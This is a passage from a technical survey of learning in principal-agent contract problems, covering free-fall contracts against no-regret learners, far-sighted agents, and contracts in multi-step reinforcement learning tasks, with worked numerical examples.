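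The rate is the same as for measuring the profit of one fixed contract, but the proven constant is much larger. For ε = δ = 0.05, the theorem requires about 6 million agents, while a standard bound for a single contract requires 738. The paper does not optimize the constant.

The principal learns more from records than from trial and error because each record shows how an agent would respond to every contract. She needs about 1/ε² records, or 1/ε³ rounds of trial and error, to bring her average loss from linear contracts down to ε. The difference is far greater for general contracts. Poiani and colleagues note that if she learned each agent's type after posting the contract, her regret would be of order √(mT). With m = 10 outcomes and T = 1,000,000 rounds, that is about 3,200, compared with 285,000 when she sees only outcomes. But such records are hard to get because agents usually keep their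 costs and options private.

Another approach is to fit a model of profit to data and use it to search for a good contract. Ordinary neural networks represent continuous functions, so they smooth over the jumps in profit, and the best contract is often exactly at the edge of a jump. In 2023, Wang and colleagues designed a network whose estimate of profit is linear within each region of contracts but can jump from one region to the next. Chen and colleagues count this among the field's empirical work, and it has no regret guarantees like those above.

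### Agents that see the learning coming

All the online results so far assume that an agent cares only about the current round. This is reasonable on a platform where a different agent takes each task. If the same agent returns, it may accept a loss now to get better terms later.

In the example with success rates of 80% and 30%, the agent is willing to work for a prize of 0.5 and earns 0.15 a round. But it could shirk whenever the prize is below 0.62, so that the principal concludes it won't work for less. She would then pay 0.62, because she would keep 0.304 a round, compared with 0.3 if she paid nothing. The agent would earn 0.246 a round. Shirking at a prize of 0.6 costs the agent 0.05 a round, so ten test rounds at that prize would cost it 0.5, which it would recover within six rounds at the higher prize. The agents in Deng and Li's model, who conceal their actions, exploit the principal's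 learning in a similar way.

*Learning to Lead* (Wu, Zhong and Yang, 2025) gives an algorithm for a principal who faces such an agent. The agent knows the algorithm and plans ahead, but values a payoff in the next round at γ times the same payoff now, for some γ below 1. The principal can therefore reduce the temptation by waiting before she acts on what she has seen. Suppose γ = 0.9 and she waits 100 rounds. In the example, even a permanent rise in the prize from 0.5 to 0.62 is then worth less than 0.00003 to the agent today, so the agent will not give up 0.05 to get it. If γ were 0.999, she would have to wait more than 10,000 rounds to shrink the value of a later payoff by the same factor.

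The agent in this model also has a new private type in each round and reports it before the principal acts. The principal announces in advance how she will respond to each report, possibly at random. She uses the reports to learn which responses each type prefers, through tests similar to a binary search. She then chooses the rule that looks best for her among those that leave a safety margin for honest reporting. Her regret is of order √T compared with the best rule she could use if the agent were short-sighted and she knew its preferences.

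That rate is better than T^(2/3), and far better than the general rate for ten outcomes, although the agent is more sophisticated. Several assumptions make this possible:

- The agent discounts the future, and the principal does not.
- There are finitely many types, actions and responses, so in a contract problem she chooses from a fixed list of contracts.
- Every type occurs with positive probability, and no two types have the same preferences over her responses.
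- For each type and each response, one action is strictly best for the agent.
- The rules that make honest reporting optimal include one that would still do so after any small change.

The fixed list removes the main difficulty of this section, which is searching a continuous range of payments for the edge of a jump. If the list leaves out the best contract, the regret doesn't include that loss. The reports also give the principal information she lacks in the other models. The theorem therefore does not show that a far-sighted agent is easier to learn about than a short-sighted one. It also gives no protection against an agent as patient as the principal, because such an agent would be willing to wait out any delay.

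## Agents that learn by trial and error

A principal who knows little about an agent has to learn which contract to offer, but the agent may have just as much to learn. A new employee often can't tell how much effort a job needs or which results will earn a bonus. Such an agent can't work out its best response, so it can only try different actions and repeat those that have paid well.

In *Contracting with a Learning Agent*, Guruganesh, Kolumbus and colleagues (2024) study a principal who deals with one such agent for T rounds. She knows the costs, the success rates and how the agent learns, and she can change the contract at any time. The agent makes a single choice in each round, whereas the reinforcement learning agents in the next section work on tasks with many steps.

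If the principal repeats the best fixed contract, the agent gradually learns its best response. Over a long run, she earns about as much per round as she would from an agent that knew that response from the start. She can sometimes earn more by changing the contract over time.

### Three kinds of learner

The agent's regret, like the principal's, is measured against the best fixed choice. It is the amount by which the agent's total payoff falls short of what it would have got by playing the best single action in every round under the same contracts. An agent is a no-regret learner if its regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T, whatever the principal does.

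A standard example is multiplicative weights, also called Hedge. For each action, the learner keeps a running total S of what the action would have earned so far. It gives the action a weight of e^(ηS), where η is a small number called the step size, and plays each action with probability proportional to its weight. With η = 0.001, an action whose total is 10,000 below that of the best action has e^(−10) times the best action's weight, so the learner is about 22,000 times less likely to play it.

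Multiplicative weights is also mean-based, a property that Braverman and colleagues introduced in 2018 to study auctions. If an action's total payoff is more than γT behind another's, a mean-based learner plays it with probability at most γ, where γ shrinks to zero as T grows. Over a million rounds, the learner with η = 0.001 meets this condition with γ = 1%. Several other common algorithms also meet it for suitable values of γ, including some that receive only the payoff of the action they took.

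No-swap-regret learners meet a stricter condition. If each action were replaced, in all the rounds where the learner played it, with the single action that would have done best in those rounds, the total gain must grow more slowly than T. Every no-swap-regret learner is a no-regret learner, but the converse holds in general only when there are at most two actions.

### Working for nothing

In the main example of Guruganesh and colleagues, a task is worth 1 to the principal if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. The agent has three actions. Action 1 is free and always fails, action 2 costs 1/6 and succeeds half the time, and action 3 costs 1/2 and always succeeds. The agent switches to action 2 when its share of the task's value reaches 1/3, and to action 3 when its share reaches 2/3. Either share leaves the principal an average of 1/3 a round, or 400 over 1,200 rounds, and no other fixed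 contract earns her more.

Now suppose she pays slightly more than 2/3 for the first 600 rounds and nothing for the rest. The table shows what actions 2 and 3 would have earned the agent in total, ignoring the small excess over 2/3. The total for action 1 is always 0.

| After round | Current share | Total for action 2 | Total for action 3 | Agent plays | Principal's earnings so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
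| 300 | 2/3 | 50 | 50 | action 3 | 100 |
| 600 | 2/3 | 100 | 100 | action 3 | 200 |
| 900 | 0 | 50 | −50 | action 2 | 350 |
| 1,200 | 0 | 0 | −200 | action 2 | 500 |

While the pay lasts, actions 2 and 3 both earn the agent about 1/6 a round, and the small extra payment makes it choose action 3. Once the pay stops, each round takes 1/2 off the total for action 3 but only 1/6 off the total for action 2, so the agent switches to action 2 almost immediately. It stays there until the end because the total for action 2 remains above zero, the total for doing nothing. The principal gets a success in half of these rounds without paying, and ends with 500 instead of 400. In general, she earns 5T/12 instead of T/3.

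The agent earned 100 in the first half and lost it all in the second. It has no regret, since no single action would have earned more than 0 over all 1,200 rounds. But its swap regret is 100, because it would have earned 100 more by doing nothing in the 600 rounds when it played action 2.

These figures assume that the agent always plays the leading action, which an agent using multiplicative weights does only approximately. With a million rounds, a step size of 0.001 and a share of 0.687 in the first half, the principal averages about 0.403 a round, compared with 0.417 in the ideal case and 0.333 under the best fixed contract. Most of the shortfall from the ideal case comes from the first half, when the agent is slow to tell actions 2 and 3 apart.

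Over a long run, the principal can't average more than the highest possible welfare, which is 1/2 in this example, because a no-regret agent earns at least about as much as it would by doing nothing.

### Why two phases are enough

Guruganesh and colleagues call this kind of contract a free-fall contract, because the agent falls through its actions once the pay stops. They prove that no other plan using only linear contracts earns the principal more against mean-based agents in general.

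The proof starts from a simple fact about totals. If the average share over the first t rounds is ᾱ, action i would have earned t(ᾱR_i − c_i), so the leading action is the best response to the average share. The principal therefore only has to steer one number. Any plan for doing so can be turned into a free-fall contract in four steps, none of which lowers her profit:

1. If the agent plays the same action for a stretch of rounds, replace the shares in that stretch with their average. The agent does the same work for the same total pay.
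2. If the average share stays exactly at a switching point, raise it very slightly, so that the agent takes the more productive action.
3. The agent now never moves up to a costlier action. To do so, it would first have to spend a stretch on the lower action with the average share exactly at the switching point, and step 2 has removed all such stretches.
4. If the principal still pays something after the first stretch, split that pay into some rounds at the last switching point the agent passed and some unpaid rounds. Then move the paid rounds to the front, where the agent does more productive work for the same share.

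Suppose the principal pays 2/3 for 600 rounds and 1/6 for the other 600, which earns her 450. The second half costs the same as 150 rounds at 2/3 and 450 unpaid rounds. If she puts the 150 paid rounds first, the agent plays action 3 in them instead of action 2, and her earnings rise to 475. The average share over all 1,200 rounds is then 5/12. The agent keeps working until this average falls to 1/3, so she can shorten the paid phase from 750 rounds to 600 and earn 500.

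The best plan starts with the share at one switching point and ends when the average share reaches the same point or a lower one. The principal pays in a fraction of rounds equal to the second share divided by the first, which here is 1/3 divided by 2/3, or one half. This plan is easy to find because n actions give only about n²/2 pairs of switching points to compare. The result also holds for a principal who starts from any non-linear contract and only scales all its payments up or down together.

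A principal who can change each payment separately may do better. With several outcomes, the average contract can move between actions by many routes, and the actions no longer follow a single order. Guruganesh and colleagues used a computer search to find a case with four actions and four outcomes in which free-fall contracts earn at most 0.753 a round and another plan earns at least 0.764, a difference of about 1.5%. They leave open how large the difference can get in other cases and whether any algorithm can find the best plan in general.

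### When the agent gains too

An agent that always plays the leading action earns the same total as it would have if it had received the average share in every round and played its best response. In the example, the average share is 1/3, so the agent earns nothing. If the principal would otherwise have paid a fixed share of 2/3, the agent loses 1/6 per round. If she would have paid 1/3, the agent loses nothing, and the principal's gain comes entirely from higher welfare.

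The agent gains if its average share is above its share in the best fixed contract. This can happen in a milder version of the equal-revenue setting, where a linear contract has to give the agent almost all the revenue to get the most productive work. Suppose four actions bring in 1.05, 2, 4 and 8 and cost the agent 0, 0.5, 2 and 5.5. The best fixed linear contract pays nothing, so the agent takes the free action and gets 0, while the principal gets 1.05 a round.

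With a free-fall contract, the principal pays 87.5% for the first 60% of the rounds and then nothing. The agent takes the fourth action while she pays, then the third for about 10% of the rounds, and the second for the last 30%. The principal now averages 1.60 a round and the agent 0.55.

Guruganesh and colleagues show that, in a similar setting with n actions, welfare can rise by a factor of order n and the agent's payoff by a factor of order log n. Small changes to the rewards and costs do not remove these gains. In auctions, by contrast, a seller who faces a mean-based buyer can take the whole surplus.

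### Why no-swap-regret agents are immune

The free-fall contract does not work on a no-swap-regret agent. Such an agent has almost no swap regret, so each action it plays is nearly a best response to the average of the contracts it received in the rounds when it played that action. The principal earns the same from those rounds as if she had offered the average contract in each of them, so she can't do much better than with the best fixed contract. In the example, the average share over the rounds with action 2 is about zero. Action 2 is a poor response to a share of zero, so a no-swap-regret agent would soon stop working.

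Lin and Chen (2024), in *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent*, put numbers on this argument. Let U* be what the principal earns per round from an agent that best-responds, and let R be a cap on expected rewards. Let G be a margin such that, for every action, some contract makes it better for the agent than any other action by at least G. For large enough T, they prove two bounds on the principal's average profit:

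- If the agent's swap regret is at most S, she can't earn more than U* + (R/G) × S/T, even if she knows the algorithm and changes the contract every round.
- If the agent's ordinary regret is at most Q, she can earn at least U* − (4R/√G) × √(Q/T) with a fixed contract, even if she knows only Q and not the algorithm.

In the three-action example, R is 1 and G is 1/12, because a half share makes action 2 better than both alternatives by 1/12. Good no-swap-regret algorithms have swap regret of order n√T, or about 3,000 for three actions and a million rounds. The first bound then limits the principal to about 0.37 a round, less than the 0.403 she gets when the agent uses multiplicative weights. The second bound is much weaker. With ordinary regret of order √(nT), it is still negative after a million rounds and reaches 0.28 only after about ten billion.

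The second bound has a square root because a small mistake by the agent can hurt the principal a lot. If the agent's average regret is δ, it might take an action that is worse for it by √δ in a fraction √δ of the rounds, and the principal could lose the whole reward in each of those rounds. Lin and Chen prove that losses on the order of √δ do occur in some problems. Their example is about persuasion, where the principal influences the agent with information instead of pay.

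Immunity also requires that the agent have no private information. If it has a private type, as bidders do in auctions, the principal can sometimes earn much more than U* even from a no-swap-regret agent.

### When the end date is uncertain

The free-fall contract is easiest to use when the principal knows when the work will end. If the example ends after 600 rounds instead of 1,200, she has earned 200, the same as under a fixed contract. If it continues past round 1,200, the agent no longer works for free, and she has to pay a share of 1/3 again to keep it on action 2. Paying this share keeps her lead over the fixed contract at 100. That lead is 25% of the fixed contract's earnings at round 1,200 and 2.5% at round 12,000.

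Guruganesh and colleagues prove that any such advantage must fade, because the principal can beat the best fixed contract only by letting the average share fall, and the average can't fall below zero. To measure how much extra profit a falling average can still produce, they use the area under the graph of expected reward against the share, from zero up to the current average. In the example this area is at most 1/6, because the reward is 0 for shares up to 1/3 and 1/2 for shares between 1/3 and 2/3.

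To stay ahead by a fraction ε, she must use up at least ε × U* × ln 2 of this area every time the elapsed time doubles. With ε = 10%, that is about 0.023 per doubling, so an area of 1/6 lasts for at most about 7.2 doublings. She therefore can't guarantee a 10% advantage at every possible end date if the latest is more than about 148 times the earliest. For a 20% advantage, the maximum ratio is about 12. These limits also apply if she chooses her plan at random.

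If she can beat the fixed contract when she knows the end date, she can always beat it by a smaller margin when she knows only the range in which the end will fall. In the example, she can use the free-fall contract for 1,200 rounds and then pay 1/3, which keeps her at least 2.5% ahead at every end date from round 1,200 to round 12,000.

### Smaller gains in zero-sum games

A learner can lose something even when nobody can exploit it in every round. *No Coin Left Behind* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) measured this loss in zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. Contracts are not zero-sum, since effort can benefit both sides, so the results apply more to the learning algorithms than to contracts.

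The first source of loss is the time it takes to abandon bad actions. Suppose a learner uses multiplicative weights with two actions, and one is worse by a fixed amount every round. Its total loss is about (ln 2)/η, or 693 for η = 0.001, whatever that amount is, because when the amount is smaller, the learner loses less per round but takes proportionally longer to abandon the worse action. More generally, the opponent's gain from playing a fixed strategy is proportional to the number of inferior actions divided by η.

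A larger step size reduces this loss but makes the learner react more strongly to recent rounds. An opponent can then alternate between two strategies so that the learner keeps responding to the wrong one, which gains the opponent an amount of order ηT in most randomly generated games. The learner does best with η of order 1/√T. Over a million rounds, 1/η and ηT are both 1,000 when η = 0.001, but they are 100 and 10,000 when η = 0.01. With the smaller step size, the learner loses on the order of 0.001 a round, far less than the 1/12 a round that the principal gains from the free-fall contract in the example.

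### Hard plans

Outside simple contracts, the best plan against a learner can be hard to compute. Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman (2025), in *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners*, proved this for learners that use multiplicative weights. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find a plan whose total payoff over T rounds is within cT of the best possible, for some constant c > 0. An earlier hardness result applied only to a learner without the no-regret property, and it ruled out only getting within a constant of the best total.

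*The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) extended the result to every deterministic mean-based learner whose γ shrinks fast enough. The extended result holds even if the planner can randomise in every round.

The proof uses the same mechanism as the free-fall contract. The game represents a network of points and links, and each point has an action for the learner that earns the planner a reward. The planner first makes that action attractive, then collects the reward while the action's total falls. Each link has an "alarm" action that earns the planner nothing, and the learner switches to it if the planner has made the actions at both ends of the link attractive. To plan well, the planner therefore has to find a large set of points with no links between them, which is NP-hard even to approximate.

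The games in this proof are artificial. The number of actions grows with the number of rounds, and c is at most about 2% of the highest reward per round and may be much smaller. The hardness disappears in zero-sum games, where a planner who responds to the learner's current probabilities in each round comes within the learner's regret of the best possible total. The hardness also does little to protect a paid agent, because a principal can exploit the agent without finding the best plan, and free-fall contracts are easy to compute.

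### Would the agent notice that pay has stopped?

One objection is that nobody would work 600 rounds for nothing just because the previous 600 were well paid. Guruganesh and colleagues cite evidence that people's behaviour in repeated interactions is consistent with no-regret learning, but that evidence comes from studies of bidders in auctions. It is easier to imagine a bidder adjusting slowly to changing prices than a worker failing to notice that their pay has stopped.

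The free-fall contract depends on the agent giving old rounds as much weight as recent ones. Suppose the agent in the example instead plays whichever action would have earned most over the last 100 rounds. After the pay stops, the average share over the last 100 rounds falls from 2/3 to 1/3 within 50 rounds, and then the agent stops working. The principal gains about 8 from the unpaid work instead of 100. However, an agent with such a short memory generally loses the no-regret guarantee.

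The agent could also read the contract before it acts. Lin and Chen describe learners that receive a signal each round and run a separate copy of their algorithm for each signal. If the signal is the current contract, the agent learns one response to a share of 2/3 and another to a share of zero. The good years under the first contract then no longer affect its behaviour under the second. With two contracts, the standard regret bound rises only by a factor of √2. An agent that faces many slightly different contracts would need to group similar ones.

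The objection is therefore strong when the agent can see the terms, as it usually can in a written contract, but weaker when pay depends on rules that the agent has to infer. For example, an intern who hopes for a job offer may not know that the employer has stopped hiring. Guruganesh and colleagues also mention credit scoring, where lenders hide the rules to prevent people from gaming them.

### Choosing an algorithm for a paid agent

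Someone who sends out a program to do paid work can end up worse off by choosing the algorithm with the strongest guarantee. The table shows the agent's average payoff in the two examples when the principal knows the algorithm and the end date and makes the best use of linear contracts.

| Example | Mean-based agent | No-swap-regret agent |
|---|---|---|
| Three actions, best fixed share is 1/3 or 2/3 | 0 | 0 or 1/6 |
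| Four actions, best fixed share is 0 | 0.55 | 0 |

In the second example, the mean-based agent earns more because the principal can profit from paying it well at first. She has no reason to do this for a no-swap-regret agent, which would stop working as soon as the pay stopped. But the mean-based agent earns more only if she knows how it learns and expects it to keep learning that way. If she is unsure, she may offer the fixed contract that pays nothing.

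No-swap-regret learning can also be slower. With 100 actions and a million rounds, the standard bounds are of order 100,000 for swap regret and 10,000 for ordinary regret. Any no-regret algorithm protects an agent with only two actions, so the agent's owner can choose the faster one.

The principal also needs to know about the agent. *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners* (2026) studies a player who uses advice about the other side's learning algorithm to compute a good strategy faster. To plan a free-fall contract, the principal must also know the agent's costs, because they determine the switching points. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (2025) considers a learner that accepts limited extra regret to make its payoffs harder to infer. A paid agent would do this by occasionally taking a worse action so that the principal can't tell exactly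 how much pay it needs.

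## Contracts in tasks with many steps

The agents in the previous section made one choice per round, and that choice did not affect what they could do next. In many jobs, earlier steps do affect later ones. For example, a provider might have to clean a hospital's records before it can summarise them well. This section returns to agents that know their options and best-respond. These agents also plan ahead, so they will accept a loss at one step if it leads to better pay later.

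### States, actions and contracts

Computer scientists model a task with many steps as a Markov decision process. At each step, the task is in some state, which describes its current situation, and the agent takes an action. The probability of each possible next state depends only on the current state and the action. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state, and reinforcement learning finds good policies by trial and error.

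*Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Dütting and colleagues, 2024) adds a principal to this model. In each state, she offers the agent a contract, and the agent then takes a hidden action. The action leads to a random outcome, which determines her reward, the agent's payment and the probability of each next state. Payments are never negative, and each party wants to maximize its own total payoff over the whole job.

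The main example has two steps. At each step the agent can work at a cost of 0.8 or shirk for free. The outcome is good 90% of the time if the agent works and 10% of the time if it shirks. A good outcome is worth 14/9 (about 1.56) to the principal, and a bad one is worth nothing. The first outcome determines which of two states the job moves to, but the agent has the same choice in both.

### Why early pay depends on later pay

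To get the agent to work at the second step, the principal has to pay 1 for a good outcome. Working raises the chance of a good outcome by 80 percentage points, so this payment adds 0.8 to the agent's average pay, which just covers the cost of working. On average, the agent keeps 0.1 and the principal keeps 0.5.

At the first step, the agent also considers what it will earn at the second. It is willing to work if

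prize for a good outcome + later payoff after a good outcome − later payoff after a bad outcome ≥ 1.

If the principal offers a prize of 1 at the second step whatever happened at the first, the agent's later payoff is 0.1 either way. That payoff then doesn't affect the agent's choice at the first step, so the first prize must also be 1. If a bad first outcome ends the project, the agent would lose the later 0.1, so a first prize of 0.9 is enough. If a bad outcome instead leads to well-paid repair work, the principal has to offer more than 1 to get the agent to do the job properly in the first place.

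### Threats

The principal can get the same discount without ending the project by announcing that she will pay nothing at the second step if the first outcome is bad. The agent then expects to earn nothing after a bad first outcome, so a first prize of 0.9 is again enough.

| Plan | First prize | Second prize after a good outcome | Second prize after a bad outcome | Principal keeps | Agent keeps |
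|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No threat | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Bad outcome ends the project | 0.9 | 1 | – | 1.04 | 0.1 |
| Threat not to pay | 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 1.056 | 0.1 |

Ivanov and colleagues give 1.04 for the threat as well, but that leaves out the reward an unpaid agent sometimes produces by luck.

The agent has reason to doubt this threat, because after a bad outcome the principal would keep 0.5 by offering the usual prize and only 0.16 by offering nothing. A subgame-perfect equilibrium excludes such threats. The principal must offer the contract that is best for her, and the agent must best-respond, in every state, including those the principal hoped to avoid. Here that leads to the plan in the first row. To use the threat, the principal must be able to commit at the start to a full plan that she cannot change later.

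Ivanov and colleagues prefer the equilibrium without threats, partly because a threat can punish an agent for bad luck. Even an agent that works gets a bad first outcome 10% of the time, and if the threat is then carried out, both parties lose the benefit of the second step. An agent that is still learning will also try poor actions by mistake. Ivanov and colleagues prove that threats would gain the principal nothing if she could see the agent's actions, because she would pay only the agent's cost of following her plan, and the agent would have no later profit to lose.

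A threat is more useful when the principal never has to carry it out. *Contracting With a Reinforcement Learning Agent by Playing Trick or Treat* (Bollini, Bacchiocchi and colleagues, 2024) gives an example that fits a provider with two tasks. The provider can first clean the records, which costs it 1/4 and is worth 1 to the principal. Either way, it then writes summaries. Careful work costs 1/2 and always produces good summaries, which are worth 2 to the principal. Quick work costs 1/8 and produces good summaries half the time.

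To get careful work, the principal has to pay 3/4 for good summaries, which leaves the provider a profit of 1/4. If she treats the tasks separately, she also pays 1/4 for the cleaning and keeps 2 in total. She can instead announce that she will pay for summaries only if the provider has cleaned the records. The provider then cleans them without extra pay, because the profit on the summaries covers the cost. The principal keeps 9/4, and the provider breaks even.

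### Remembering a promise

In this example, the state at the second step is the same whether or not the provider cleaned the records. The principal therefore can't carry out the threat with a contract that depends only on the current state, and has to remember what happened earlier. Bollini and colleagues prove that memory also makes planning easier. A polynomial-time algorithm can find a nearly optimal plan with memory, whereas even approximating the best plan without memory is NP-hard.

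The number of possible histories grows exponentially with the number of steps, but the principal can reduce each history to one number, called the promise, which is the profit the agent can still expect if it follows her recommendations. When the provider starts on the summaries, the promise is 1/4 if it has cleaned the records and 0 if it hasn't. The algorithm works backwards from the last step and finds the most the principal can keep for each combination of state and promise.

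To keep the list of promises finite, the algorithm rounds them to a grid. This rounding may let the agent gain slightly by ignoring a recommendation. The principal corrects this by adding a small share of her remaining profit to every payment, as in the earlier method for uncertain costs. The algorithm may still be slow in practice. For a job with ten steps, and rewards and payments of at most 1 per step, guaranteeing a total loss of at most 0.1 requires a grid of about 48 million promises for each state and step.

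### Solving the two problems in turn

Ivanov and colleagues look for the equilibrium without threats. Their algorithm alternates between the two parties:

1. Start with any set of contracts, for example one that pays nothing in any state.
2. Work out how the agent would respond in each state to any contract the principal might offer there, assuming that the current contracts apply in all later states.
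3. Given these responses, find the best contract for the principal in each state. As in the one-step model, a linear program finds the cheapest payments for each action, but it now counts the agent's later payoff as well.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the contracts stop changing.

In one version of the example, a bad first outcome ends the project. In the first round, the agent expects no pay at the second step, so it asks for a prize of 1 at the first. The principal offers 1 at both steps. In the second round, the agent expects to earn 0.1 at the second step and will accept 0.9 at the first, so the principal cuts the first prize to 0.9.

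After one round, the contracts for the last step are correct, because the agent has no later steps to consider. After two rounds, the contracts for the last two steps are correct, and so on. If the steps run from 0 to T, the algorithm needs at most T + 1 rounds.

If the task has no last step, the algorithm can cycle without settling on a contract. In one example, the agent earns the principal 1.5 by moving the job out of its first state. When the contract pays nothing in any state, a prize of 1.25 would be enough to make the agent leave the first state, so the principal offers that. But each time the agent is in the first state, it has a 10% chance of winning this prize without working. This makes staying more attractive, so the agent now needs 1.65 to leave. That is more than the move is worth to the principal, so she withdraws the prize and the cycle begins again.

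### Learning the contracts

A principal who knows all the probabilities could work backwards from the last step. Alternating helps because each half is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, which a program can solve by trial and error. Ivanov and colleagues use deep Q-learning, in which a neural network estimates the total payoff from taking an action in a given state and acting well afterwards. One network makes these estimates for the agent and another for the principal.

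As in the one-step model, the principal can guard against small errors in these estimates by paying a little more than the minimum, which Ivanov and colleagues call nudging. If the estimate of the agent's payoff from each action may be off by up to 0.01, she needs to make the action she wants look better than the others by at least 0.02. In the two-step example, she can do this by raising the prize by 0.025, which costs her 0.0225 on average. Nudging costs more when the outcomes are weaker evidence of what the agent did.

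Ivanov and colleagues first tested the method on randomly generated projects with ten steps and 1,023 states. In each state, the agent chose between a free action and a costly one, and each action produced its usual outcome 90% of the time. The projects were small enough to compute the exact equilibrium, in which the principal pays for effort in about 60% of the states. The researchers ran the method five times on each of three projects, without nudging, and tested the resulting contracts on an agent that always best-responds. The principal's profit was about 2% below the equilibrium value, although she tried to induce the right action in only about 90% of the states. Most of her errors were probably in states that the project rarely reached or where the choice made little difference.

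### The Coin Game

The second test used the Coin Game, in which two agents, one red and one blue, move around a grid collecting red and blue coins. An agent earns 1 for a coin of its own colour and 0.2 for one of the other colour. Their total earnings are highest if each leaves the other's coins alone, but selfish agents take both colours. This time the principal is an outside benefactor who wants to raise the agents' total earnings while paying as little as possible. She can see what the agents do, so this test does not involve hidden effort.

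Ivanov and colleagues required contracts that make cooperation each player's best choice whatever the other does. They explain why with a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 2 if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player gets nothing and the other gets 4. Paying each player 1 when both cooperate makes cooperation an equilibrium, but there is still another equilibrium in which neither cooperates, and the players may end up there. If the principal also promises 2 to a player who cooperates alone, neither can do better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does. This second promise costs her nothing as long as both cooperate.

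On a 7 × 7 grid with 50 steps per game, the trained contracts led to the same total earnings as full cooperation, and payments were just over 30% of those earnings. When the researchers trained new players from scratch under these contracts, total earnings and payments stayed close to their earlier levels, and the players followed the principal's recommendations in 80% to 90% of states.

For comparison, a simple hand-coded rule paid each player a fixed proportion of what the other earned. With the same budget, this rule led to clearly lower total earnings, because it paid too much in some states and too little in others.

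The method did worse on a smaller grid, 3 × 3 with 20 steps, which should have been easier. The new players found strategies that earned them 5% to 10% more than the recommended ones, and total earnings were no higher than under the fixed proportion. Nudging the players with extra payments worth 10% of total earnings brought them to the level of full cooperation, while the fixed proportion still fell short after the same increase.

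These results don't show that an ordinary principal would profit from such contracts. The benefactor in the experiment valued each unit of the players' earnings at ten units of payment, so she was willing to pay a lot for a small improvement.

### Payments and reward shaping

Most earlier work on games of this kind used reward shaping, in which the designer changes the rewards that the players receive in training. Contracts and shaped rewards both change what an agent tries to maximise, but a shaped reward is only a number in the training program. The designer pays nothing for it and can make it negative to punish the agent. In the two-step example, a designer could get the agent to work by adding 1 to its training reward for each good outcome. To get the same behaviour with a contract, the principal pays 1.8 on average, out of an expected reward of 2.8.

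Reward shaping is therefore the better choice for someone who trains the agent and bears its costs. A hospital group that hires an outside provider can't change how the provider trains its agent, but it can offer to pay for results.

The method of Ivanov and colleagues partly mixes the two. The principal pays the agents, but while learning which contracts to offer, she uses estimates of their payoffs that an outside provider would normally keep private. Only the later tests treat the agents as independent.

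### Contracts that agents propose

The hand-coded rule in the Coin Game was based on an earlier approach that needs no principal. In *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022), one agent proposes a contract before the game starts, and any other agent can veto it. The contract moves rewards between the agents according to what they do. In one of the paper's games, apples grow only if someone cleans a nearby river, but cleaning earns no reward. An agent that wants apples can offer to pay another for each polluted square it cleans.

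Christoffersen and colleagues prove that if the agents can write detailed enough contracts, every subgame-perfect equilibrium gives them the highest possible total reward. The agent that proposes the contract gets the whole gain. In their Prisoner's Dilemma, each player loses 2 if neither cooperates and 1 if both do. One player can propose a contract that fines anyone who refuses to cooperate and requires the other player to pay the proposer 1 for signing. When both cooperate, the other player loses 2 in total, the same as without a contract, and the proposer loses nothing.

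This result avoids the main difficulty of hidden effort, because the contract can depend directly on what the agents do and can fine them.

### Learning over many repetitions

If the principal doesn't know how likely each outcome is, she can learn by repeating the job. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Contractual Reinforcement Learning*, prove regret bounds for a principal who sees the agent's action after each step but can base the payment only on the next state. Seeing the actions helps her learn their likely results. If she also knows the agent's costs, her regret over T repetitions is of order √T, even if the agent plans ahead over the whole job. If she doesn't know the costs, the paper's bound is of order T^(2/3) and covers only jobs with one step.

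With more than two outcomes, both bounds are better than the best possible rate for a principal who sees only the outcomes. The bound for jobs with many steps depends on several technical assumptions and has a large constant. Wu and colleagues leave open whether an algorithm can achieve that bound without heavy computation.

They define regret against the best plan the principal could commit to, but they look for that plan by working backwards and picking the best contract in each state. In the two-step example, this method would find the plan that earns 1 and miss the one that uses a threat and earns 1.056. Bollini and colleagues therefore classify the solution as a subgame-perfect equilibrium, and the regret bounds are best read as comparisons with a plan that makes no threats.

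### When the agent has the wrong model

An agent that plans ahead may be wrong about where its actions lead. In *Contracting with an Agent under Model Mismatch*, Yılmaz, Villin and colleagues (2026) study a principal who knows both the true probabilities and what the agent believes. They simulated 20 random jobs with five states, three actions and three steps. The principal promised more pay, paid less and made a larger profit than in jobs where both parties had the right probabilities. The agent earned less than it expected.

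A one-step case shows how this can happen. Suppose work costs the agent 0.1, and the agent believes that work leads to a rare outcome 10% of the time. The true rate is 1%, and shirking never leads to that outcome. The principal can promise a prize of 1 for it. The agent works because it expects to break even, but the principal pays only 0.01 on average, so the agent loses 0.09 on average. An agent that learned from experience would eventually notice, but the agent in the simulation does not update its beliefs.

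In *Fair Contracts in Principal-Agent Games with Heterogeneous Types* (2025), a principal learns linear contracts while several agents with different abilities learn to respond to them.

### One contract for several attempts

So far the principal has offered a new contract at each step. She may instead offer one contract for the whole job and let the agent decide which steps to take. In *Sequential Contracts*, Ezra, Feldman and Schlesinger (2024) study an agent that can make several attempts, see the result of each and stop whenever it likes. It spends effort on every attempt but submits only the best result. For example, a data scientist may try several models and deliver only the most accurate one.

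Suppose a project is worth 1 if it succeeds. The agent has two independent methods that cost 0.1 each. Method A succeeds half the time and method B a quarter of the time. The agent tries A if the prize is at least 0.2. If A fails, it tries B if the prize is at least 0.4. If it had to decide on both methods in advance, as in the earlier model of combinable actions, it would need a prize of 0.8 to include B, because B would be wasted whenever A succeeded. The principal does best with a prize of 0.2, which leaves her 0.4 on average. Raising the prize to 0.4 to get the agent to try B as well would leave her 0.375.

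With more possible results, the agent faces the Pandora's box problem, which Martin Weitzman solved in the 1970s. A searcher can open boxes at a cost and keep the best prize found. Each box has a reservation value, the prize in hand that would make the searcher indifferent between stopping and opening that box. The best strategy is to open the boxes from the highest reservation value to the lowest, and to stop when the best prize so far exceeds the next box's reservation value.

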